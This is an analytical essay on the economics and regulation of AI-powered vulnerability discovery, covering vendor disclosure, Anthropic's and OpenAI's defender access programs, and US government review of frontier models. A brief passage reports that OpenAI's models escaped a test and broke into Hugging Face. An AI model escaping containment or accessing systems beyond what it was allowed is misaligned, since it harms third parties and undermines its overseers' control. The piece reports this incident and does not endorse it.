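Because AI searches are cheap, vendors will know about many more flaws before they ship a product. Sistany argues that reporting rules for vendors largely don't cover this knowledge. If a vendor finds a flaw, rates it as serious and ships the product anyway, the Cyber Resilience Act requires no report until the vendor learns that attackers have used the flaw, even if someone has already published an exploit.

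Software makers bear only part of the cost because, in practice, an authority can often establish that an attack took place but cannot tell what a vendor's engineers knew without inspecting the company. The operator cannot tell either, and may be running software with a flaw that the vendor recorded months earlier and chose not to fix.

Sistany proposes measuring these decisions with release coverage, the share of known flaws that a vendor fixes before shipping:

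release coverage = flaws fixed before release / flaws identified before release.

An identified flaw is one that the vendor has confirmed, checked for duplicates and traced to that release. A fixed flaw is no longer in the product, so a mitigation does not count. If a vendor identifies 200 flaws, fixes 150 and mitigates another 20 by telling customers to keep the product off the internet, its release coverage is 75 per cent and it has shipped 50 known flaws.

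No vendor publishes this figure. Sistany expects the flaws vendors leave unfixed to be worse than a random sample, because vendors tend to do the cheap repairs first. Flaws that are expensive to repair often involve a product's basic design, such as which components trust each other, and these design flaws can be especially useful to an attacker. He acknowledges that some dangerous programming mistakes are easy to correct.

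A vendor could also improve its score by searching less. If the same vendor had used a weaker scanner that missed 40 of the 50 flaws it did not fix, it would have identified 160 flaws and fixed 150. Its release coverage would have been 94 per cent, although the product would be the same. Sistany therefore wants vendors to publish what they scanned and how, alongside the percentage. Buyers would need some expertise to judge that description, and small operators often lack it.

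A compliance specialist told Sistany that the reporting duty might already encourage repairs, because a vendor that fixes a flaw early will never have to report an attack on it within 24 hours. Sistany accepts that this gives vendors a reason to fix some flaws sooner. But it does not give them more engineers, and it encourages them to prioritise the flaws that outsiders are most likely to find over those that would do the most harm.

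From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to a risk assessment, according to its first annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*. Sistany is therefore too pessimistic when he describes the rules as requiring a process for handling flaws, not the repair of any particular flaw before a particular release. The duty depends on what the vendor knows, although the Commission's guidance leaves some room to ship on schedule when a flaw is found late. Sistany's practical objection still applies, because an authority would have to find out what the vendor knew.

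### Would vendors stop looking?

A vendor that must fix every flaw it knows about can save money by learning of fewer flaws. Sistany calls this requirement a "tax on looking" and credits the warning to the security researcher Eric Rescorla.

Rescorla's own argument was broader. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned whether society gains from finding and publishing flaws at all. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on everyone who has not patched, at a cost of *C*pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless attackers find the flaw themselves, which happens with probability *p*. They then use it in secret for a while, at an extra cost of *C*priv, before it becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

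*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If public attacks would cost $10 million and secret ones $2.5 million, disclosing a flaw would reduce total losses only if the chance of attackers finding it themselves were above 80 per cent. Rescorla thought such rediscovery was rare. In his most favourable reading of the data, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws in a program, and he could not rule out that searching had no measurable effect on how many were left.

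AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret because it makes rediscovery more likely. It may also raise *C*pub by helping attackers exploit published flaws faster, so the calculation does not clearly favour publishing every flaw. The calculation is different when the vendor fixes a flaw before anyone has bought the product, because there are no unpatched customers to attack and *C*pub is therefore zero. Rescorla noted that fixing a flaw without disclosing it would alter his conclusion. His doubts about routine disclosure are therefore no reason for vendors to search less before a release.

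Software makers still have an incentive not to look for flaws. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, points out that existing law does not require manufacturers to search their older products for flaws. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will require regular security tests of newer products, but a vendor could choose a weak test.

Sistany proposes an independent record of the flaws a vendor has found. The idea comes from US federal agencies, which must send scan results automatically to CISA. Some of their repair deadlines start when a scan detects a flaw, but CISA would see less data from an agency that scanned less. For vendors, an auditor could have access to the list of findings, or a buyer could require such a list in the contract. No such arrangement exists yet. Sistany suggests a test of his argument: if lawmakers impose the duty without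 the record, the number of flaws vendors find should fall.

Such a record would also be a security risk. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws in widely used products would save an attacker most of the work of finding them, and every auditor with a copy would be another target. An auditor could reduce the risk by holding only counts and hashes (the short codes that Anthropic publishes for its own findings) and asking for details when a dispute arose.

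Outside researchers already provide part of the record. When Anthropic or Google reports a flaw to a vendor, that company knows the date, and the vendor cannot later claim ignorance. As searching gets cheaper, vendors protect themselves less by not looking for flaws, because somebody else will probably report them with a deadline. This pressure is strongest for open-source code and popular products. Few outsiders can obtain a specialised turbine controller to examine, so an independent record would be most useful for the kind of equipment that infrastructure operators depend on.

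### Maintainers have nothing to sell

Making the producer pay works only if the producer has revenue. A volunteer who maintains a free library cannot raise its price to cover a week of repairs, and a lawsuit would be more likely to end the project than to improve it. Open-source licences normally supply the code "as is", without warranty. These terms are fairer for free code than they are for a commercial product, because the user has paid nothing and can inspect and repair the code.

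European law largely accepts this. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to open-source software supplied commercially, but contributing code does not by itself make a person responsible for the product. Foundations and similar bodies that support projects used in commercial products are called stewards under the Act. They have lighter duties and face no fines. They must report attacks and serious incidents only as far as they take part in development, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency. A project that sells a paid version may still count as a manufacturer.

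The Act instead makes the manufacturer responsible for every component in its product, including free ones. Under the Act's recitals, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component should tell the maintainer, fix the flaw and, where applicable, share the fix. This puts the legal duty on the company that earns money from the code. But the maintainer still has to read the report and review the fix. If 50 manufacturers use the same library, several may report the same flaw in different words.

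Maintainers are already struggling to keep up with vulnerability reports. By 22 May 2026, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down, saying they needed more time to design patches.

Some maintainers had made more specific demands before Mythos Preview existed. In 2025 the FFmpeg developers publicly complained that Google was using AI to find flaws in their code and leaving volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to send patches or money. Nick Wellnhofer was the volunteer maintainer of libxml2, a library that many programs use to read structured data. In June 2025 he said he was spending several hours a week on security reports. He announced that he would stop keeping flaws secret to suit finders' schedules and would treat them like any other bug.

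The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) asks for support for maintainers, help with checking patches, and trusted channels for reporting flaws. After a month of using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the foundation, which hosts open-source projects, concluded that the process for validating findings and the people overseeing it mattered at least as much as the model. The foundation would probably receive some of the money it wants Europe to spend, but its conclusion fits the experience of curl, whose team found that most of the reports it assessed were not vulnerabilities.

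Money can pay for a maintainer's time if the maintainer wants to turn a hobby into a job. A manufacturer that lends an engineer to a project gives it more capacity to review patches, which neither a donation nor another automated report does directly. Maintainers who get no help can also walk away more easily than a water utility or a controller manufacturer can. Wellnhofer stepped down from libxml2 later in 2025.

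## What do early access programs cost the AI developers that run them?

The companies whose AI models produce many of these reports pay part of the cost themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of free model use to defenders, and in September OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment. Free model use usually costs a developer less than its face value, but the pledges don't include other costs, such as vetting partners, building safeguards and giving up sales of a model that seems too dangerous to release.

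### How the two programs work

Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had covered poorly. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a small town's water utility was unlikely to qualify.

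Anthropic later began selling its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is on general sale and blocks security work that could help an attacker as much as a defender. Claude Mythos has fewer blocks and goes to vetted defenders. In August, Anthropic also began letting business customers have Mythos scan their own code, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger, three-tier scheme, whose rules are in its *Cyber Verification Program*. All three tiers now include Mythos 5.2.

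OpenAI admitted a wider group of users and relied more on identity checks. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gave users who verified their identity more freedom to do security work. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI opened a specialised model to anyone who passed its highest level of checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

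OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. Individual applicants show a government ID and go through identity checks with the firm Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the program.

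| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits and making authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payments |
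| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general models that refuse less often |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploits and test attacks, with specialised models |

The tiers differ greatly in what a user can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its normal safeguards and 2 per cent with Blue access. The test mainly measured whether the models would comply, because OpenAI had trained the general model to refuse such requests.

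Google took part in a competitor's program, Glasswing, as a launch partner. The published cost figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What $100 million in credits costs

A credit works like a gift voucher. A partner with $1,000 in credits gets the model use that a customer would buy for $1,000, but Anthropic spends only what it costs to run the computers. Anthropic loses more if the partner would otherwise have paid for the same use. The cost to the giver is

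cost = *V* × (*m* + *s* × (1 − *m*)).

Here *V* is the face value of the credits, *m* is the share of the list price that covers computing, and *s* is the share of the free use that partners would have bought anyway. The second part of the formula is the profit on those lost sales.

Anthropic has not published *m* for Mythos Preview, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter to June 2026, which makes *m* about 0.48. Sacra gives a ratio of 1.72 for the third quarter, which would put *m* at 0.58. Both ratios include the cost of training new models, which does not rise when a partner uses a credit, so the true *m* is probably lower. Palazzolo discusses an 85 per cent margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that margin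 is what remains after the cost of answering customers' requests, *m* would be 0.15.

| Computing share of list price | Cost of $100 million in credits if partners would have bought none of the use | Cost if they would have bought half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $15 million | $58 million |
| 0.48 | $48 million | $74 million |
| 0.58 | $58 million | $79 million |

If partners would otherwise have bought all the usage the credits cover, the credits cost the developer the full $100 million in lost sales, whatever share of the price goes to computing. That is plausible for companies as rich as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, although they might have searched less if they had been paying.

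The calculation also assumes that Anthropic has spare computing capacity. When it doesn't, a partner's free use displaces a paying customer's, and the credit again costs its full face value. Capacity was probably scarce for part of 2026, since Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The list price is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the cost than as an estimate.

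Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million and has not published how much its partners used. Even the full amount is small for a company of its size. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), or about $185 million a day. The $100 million equals about 13 hours of revenue, and the $35 million in credits that Anthropic added for open-source security in August equals four and a half hours.

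Credits also made up nearly all of the original pledge. Anthropic gave $4 million in cash: $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash came to $1 for every $25 in credits and equals about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. Maintainers can use credits to search for flaws and draft patches, but they can't pay their living expenses with them. At $150,000 each, $4 million would employ about 27 engineers for a year.

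OpenAI's first pledge was much smaller, at $10 million in credits. The first recipients were four security companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). One of them, Calif, later developed exploits for the PHP flaws.

The $1 billion commitment in September was a hundred times larger, and OpenAI wants defenders to use it up within six months. Its cost to OpenAI is hard to work out. OpenAI describes the sum in one place as subsidised access and in another as access, training, technical support and partnerships, and does not explain how it values a subsidy. If a utility gets $100 of model use for $50, OpenAI could count either $50 or $100 towards the total. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a discount of this kind for US governments, with half-price usage and no licence fee.

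The target also seems ambitious. Divided among the roughly 40,000 small US water systems, $1 billion would be $25,000 each, and many of those systems have nobody who could use it. OpenAI acknowledges that access is only useful with training and support. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes a pilot that provides all three, starting with a small group. It is run with an organization that shares threat information among US states, towns and public utilities.

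### Vetting, monitoring and safeguards

Neither company has published what it spends on checking applicants. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant in depth with the US government.

If vetting an organisation takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, vetting 2,000 organisations would cost $4 million. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the strongest tools. Vetting 200,000 of them at the same rate would cost $400 million, four times the original credits. A developer can reach that many defenders only by using quick checks or by putting the model inside products that limit what users can ask for.

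Security conditions cost the developer less, because partners do most of the work of meeting them. Anthropic requires partners to attest that they have certain protections in place. This is cheaper than sending an inspector, but Anthropic relies on partners to describe their own security accurately.

The developer also has to monitor users after relaxing the safeguards. Anthropic keeps records of use by default and has people review activity its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to AI models, does not yet support this human review, so Anthropic limits the program there to customers with an exemption. Some would-be customers on Bedrock have to wait, and Anthropic loses their business in the meantime. OpenAI's newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something risky, according to *OpenAI debuts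 GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

Safeguards are probably a larger expense. In June Anthropic said that it didn't have safeguards strong enough to put a model like Mythos on general sale, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Such safeguards are hard to build because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Only part of this expense should be counted as a cost of early access, because a developer needs strong safeguards most when it sells to everybody. A program for 50 vetted partners lets it earn something from the model before those safeguards are ready.

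Some safeguards are specific to these programs. In the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customers worried that a model might do the same while testing their systems. Johnson reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the incident so that it would access only the systems a user had told it to.

### Checking and reporting the findings

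Anthropic also pays the six outside firms that check its open-source findings. If each review takes five hours at $100 an hour, the 6,376 reviews completed by November cost about $3.2 million. Checking the remaining 31,600 candidates at the same rate would cost about $16 million, which is equal to about two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic could afford the program even if the true cost were five times as high. A shortage of skilled people is more likely than a shortage of money, and hiring more reviewers could just move the backlog to the maintainers who receive the reports.

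Disclosure staff then send the reports, negotiate deadlines and track patches. Anthropic has not published how many people do this work or what they cost. It has acknowledged that it lacks the capacity to report every confirmed flaw, which suggests that the team is too small for the number of findings.

### Sales given up by holding back a model

The largest cost may be lost sales, which don't appear in the accounts. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra has since gone on sale with safeguards.

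Nobody outside the companies knows what these models would have earned. Lorica's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue in the June quarter was about $12 billion. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised that by 1 per cent, holding it back lost Anthropic $120 million in sales, more than the face value of the credits. After computing costs, the lost profit would have been about $60 million.

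The loss could also be much smaller. Many customers who could not buy Mythos Preview probably bought Anthropic's next-best model instead. And if computing capacity was scarce, Anthropic could have served the new customers only by turning others away. A shortage of capacity therefore raises the cost of giving credits but lowers the cost of withholding a model.

Not all of this loss should be counted as a cost of early access. A developer that judges a model too dangerous for general sale would lose those sales even without a program. The program recovers a little of the money, because partners pay once their credits run out.

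### What the developer gets in return

Some of the credits act as free samples. Sacra reports that in the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 and together accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of its revenue. They averaged about $2.2 million each. If Glasswing won Anthropic 46 customers of that average size, their revenue in a year would match the list price of the credits. Several partners also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so a good result at Amazon or Microsoft could lead to further sales.

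OpenAI similarly reaches customers through partners, which offer more than 35 security products and services that use Daybreak models. The partners keep direct access to the models and provide only the service to their clients, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

Developers also learn how skilled professionals use the models and where the safeguards block legitimate work. This caused a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn. Johnson reports that the company told members it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it. Security researchers feared that they would be training a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse, but researchers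 have to take that on trust.

Goodwill with governments is harder to value. Anthropic chose its June partners after working with the US government, and OpenAI gave American and British government testers a specialised model to evaluate. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help protect civilian infrastructure. Such cooperation may make officials more willing to buy from a developer or to listen to it when they write rules.

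### Are the programs marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable the model is. Outsiders cannot check most of the findings behind that claim, so Schneier and VulnCheck distrusted Anthropic's numbers. Valuing donated credits at list price also makes the donation look larger than it is.

The list of first recipients also supports the critics' view. Of the 17 organisations OpenAI named in April, eight were large financial companies, such as Goldman Sachs and Citi. Five of the 17 were also among Glasswing's 11 launch partners. These organisations are among the customers AI developers most want, and they could have paid.

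But their software and services also reach a great many people. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw, thousands of water utilities and hospitals no longer have to find it themselves, although they still have to install the patch. Some of the results can also be confirmed without relying on the developers' word. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, and Google fixed and assigned a CVE number to a serious Chrome flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

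Holding back a model is also an expensive way to advertise it, if the lost sales were anywhere near $120 million. The programs are probably both marketing and useful defence. OpenAI's September commitment is harder to explain as a search for customers, since small water utilities have little money to spend on AI. Both companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many credits each kind of organisation used and how many flaws it fixed with them.

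### What partners pay

Partners must first meet security conditions. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices and accounts that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and sign-in methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. An in-house team must also document its security programme, for example with a recent audit certificate. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require stronger sign-in and stop accepting long-lived access keys, the codes that programs use to connect to the model.

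A large bank already has most of this. An organisation that needed an engineer to spend a month setting it up would pay about $12,500, based on the salary used earlier. The utility in Russellville, Alabama, has no engineer of its own to assign.

Partners also pay for the model after the credits run out. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A job that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $3,750. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so a partner that ran a search of that size every month could spend nearly $240,000 a year.

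Dealing with the findings may cost more than using the model. In May Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, or about 200 each. Cloudflare, an internet services company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. If its engineers spent ten hours on each bug at $100 an hour, the work would cost $2 million. Dividing the $100 million in credits equally among the first 50 partners would also give each $2 million, so a partner could spend as much on dealing with the findings as it received in credits.

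Much of that work would have been necessary eventually, but it now comes all at once, and some of it falls to customers. One partner, Palo Alto Networks, released more than five times its usual number of patches at once, and every operator that uses its products had to decide what to do with them.

### Who is left out

Developers have good reason to limit access, because each new partner gives attackers another place to steal it from. If each partner had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 5 per cent with 50 partners, 18 per cent with 200 and 86 per cent with 2,000. The chance will vary between real partners, and a developer may notice and stop an intruder, but the risk still rises with the number of partners. It rises faster if the newest partners have the weakest security.

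Those are often the organisations that need the most help. In April, a water utility outside Glasswing could not search its own systems with Mythos Preview. It had to wait for its vendors to find and fix flaws, and would learn of them only when a patch came out, at the same time as attackers. A small software vendor outside the program was worse off, because it could not use the strongest model to search its own product before attackers acquired a similar one.

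Independent researchers can now join both programs, but only at the lower tier, where they can check and report flaws. OpenAI's test suggests that a Blue user will get very little help with a complicated exploit. Without an exploit, it can be hard to convince a vendor that a flaw matters. Attackers who use models without safeguards do not face this restriction. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

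The restrictions may also affect small operators, many of which hire an outside firm to look after their computers. Neither program lets a firm use its ordinary access for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, which it aims to decide in about a week, and does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly. OpenAI sends firms that serve clients to a partner program. If a utility's contractor has not applied, the utility gets no benefit from the contractor's access.

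Being left out of an early access program matters less than it did in April, because Fable is on general sale and cheaper models can find many flaws. Funding is also easier to get, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. Even with both, a utility with three employees could have nobody to read the results.

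## What do government early access and oversight add to developers' costs?

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the US government asks AI developers for access to their strongest models before the companies in programs like Glasswing get them. Taking part uses staff time and computing, but the largest cost is probably delay, because a developer earns nothing from a finished model until it can sell it.

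### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the system. Officials first had to design classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models get that label after consulting officials including the head of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn little about how its model performed.

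A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model. If those partners then had it to themselves for 60 days, the public would wait 90 days. An Associated Press report in Newsday described the arrangement as vetting for up to a month before public release, which leaves out the partners' period of access.

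Participation is voluntary, and section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The order provides no money for developers who take part. The only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order, which the Department of War pays.

### Staff, computing and legal work

The order doesn't specify whether officials would use a model on the developer's computers or run a copy on a government network. Remote use is probably cheaper. If testers ran 250 searches as large as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, the list price would be $5 million. If computing makes up 48 per cent of that price, as in the middle estimate for credits, it would cost Anthropic about $2.4 million. Engineers would have to install and maintain a copy on a classified network, and attackers would have another place to steal the model from.

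The White House told officials to include protections against leaks, insider threats and the theft of intellectual property. The developer still needs lawyers to negotiate the details and employees with security clearances to discuss classified results. A team of 20 engineers, security specialists and lawyers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, and computing would bring the total to about $8 million, or roughly an hour of Anthropic's revenue. These inputs are invented, but a company of that size could easily pay even ten times as much.

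A developer that disagrees with the NSA director's label has few ways to contest it. The tests are secret, the order describes no appeal, and section 5 rules out using the order to enforce any right in court. The developer could refuse to take part, but would then have to consider what else the government might do.

### What would a 30-day delay cost?

Suppose a new model would add 10 per cent to a developer's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, the model would add $18.5 million a day. Holding it back for 30 days would cost about $550 million in sales.

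The loss is smaller if the developer can run its own final tests during the same 30 days, or if customers who can't buy the model at first spend the money later. The revenue lost is

loss = *g* × *R* × *d* × (1 − *o*) × (1 − *s*).

Here *g* is the share the model adds to revenue, *R* is revenue per day and *d* is the length of the government's review in days. *o* is the share of the review that overlaps with work the developer would have done anyway, and *s* is the share of missed sales that the developer recovers later. The last column of the table subtracts computing costs at 48 per cent of the price.

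| Assumption | Revenue lost | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, and no sales made later | $554 million | $288 million |
| No overlap, but half the sales made later | $277 million | $144 million |
| 20 of the 30 days overlap, and no sales made later | $185 million | $96 million |
| 20 of the 30 days overlap, and half the sales made later | $92 million | $48 million |
| All 30 days overlap | $0 | $0 |

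Sales that come a month late cost the developer only a month's interest on the money. At 10 per cent a year, the interest on $277 million in delayed sales would be about $2 million.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin understates the profit lost on $554 million of revenue, because it subtracts salaries and research that Anthropic pays for whether or not the new model is on sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that margin as 11 per cent for the quarter, which would put the lost profit at $61 million.

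The formula leaves out competitors. If a rival releases a similar model during the 30 days, some customers will switch and may not come back, so the loss could continue long after the review. A review that rivals can avoid could cost a developer more than one that delays every leading developer equally, because an equal delay gives none of them an advantage.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

Anthropic put two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on sale on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched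 both models off for everyone.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

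The models were unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $12 billion, so if the models had been generating 10 per cent of that revenue, the company would have lost about $250 million in sales. The true loss was probably smaller, because customers had only had three days to start using the models and could go back to older ones.

The forecasting company FutureSearch also thought the direct damage was small. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept the central forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion after the ban. Anthropic's fastest-growing product, Claude Code, ran on models that the letter did not affect.

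The ban increased the risk of a bad outcome. FutureSearch lowered the bottom of its range for Anthropic's stock market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after Commerce lifted the controls. It didn't expect a full recovery, because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product. The ban did not prevent Anthropic from going public in November.

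Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors. In its prospectus, the company described the June restrictions and said similar ones could follow. It also listed earlier disputes, including the president's February order that federal agencies stop using its models.

The letter could add to other developers' costs too. Mayer Brown notes that the government had previously treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and that companies had relied on three official opinions to that effect. If Commerce now counts remote use of an AI model as an export, a developer may need to know the nationality of every user and employee who can reach the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider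 whether they need nationality checks. At an assumed $2 a person, checking ten million users would cost $20 million, and some would probably leave rather than provide a passport.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. On 26 June it released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

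The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. For a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a model that raised revenue by 10 per cent would have brought in about $220 million in that time. OpenAI probably lost less, because the partners could already use the models and other customers could still buy its older ones.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A developer can have a good financial reason to accept a voluntary review if refusing makes a forced withdrawal more likely. If a forced withdrawal would last 90 days and cost $1.66 billion, a review that costs $92 million in lost revenue has to lower the chance of a withdrawal by about 6 percentage points to pay for itself. A review that costs the full $554 million has to lower it by about 33 points.

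Anthropic's models were offline for less than ninety days, but at the time nobody could rule out an outage that long. On 18 June, FutureSearch's forecast range for Fable 5's return extended to the end of January 2027.

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and made the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the government now sets the standard, helps choose who gets a model early and approves its general release, which together work as licensing even though no single step does. A developer considering an objection can look at what happened to Anthropic.

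Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that has many other complaints about the president, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order was really setting up an involuntary approval system and that events in June had confirmed it.

Just Security, a legal publication, had been less worried about the order, because a compulsory permit system needs a legal basis and courts would quickly block one without it. The wording of section 3 supports that view, since it does not authorise a licence. But that limit applies only to section 3. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and Commerce relied on export control law instead. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. A model might be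 out of date in a few months, so its developer can lose most of the benefit of winning before a court rules.

The lack of rules affects a developer's costs more than what the policy is called. A licensing law could set a deadline, a published standard and a right of appeal, and a company could plan its launch around them. Anthropic had none of these in June. The head of the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. It also noted that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

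Officials finished the section 3 framework by 1 August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing a model with other governments. OpenAI, for example, has given British government testers a model to evaluate, so a ban could end that work or force the company to ask permission first.

### The September Accord and its deadlines

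On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate agreement with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The president also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

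The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
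| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord |

Hiring 30 people at $300,000 each and paying an auditor $5 million would cost a company $14 million a year. That is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue, and the added cost may be lower still because these companies already employ safety staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

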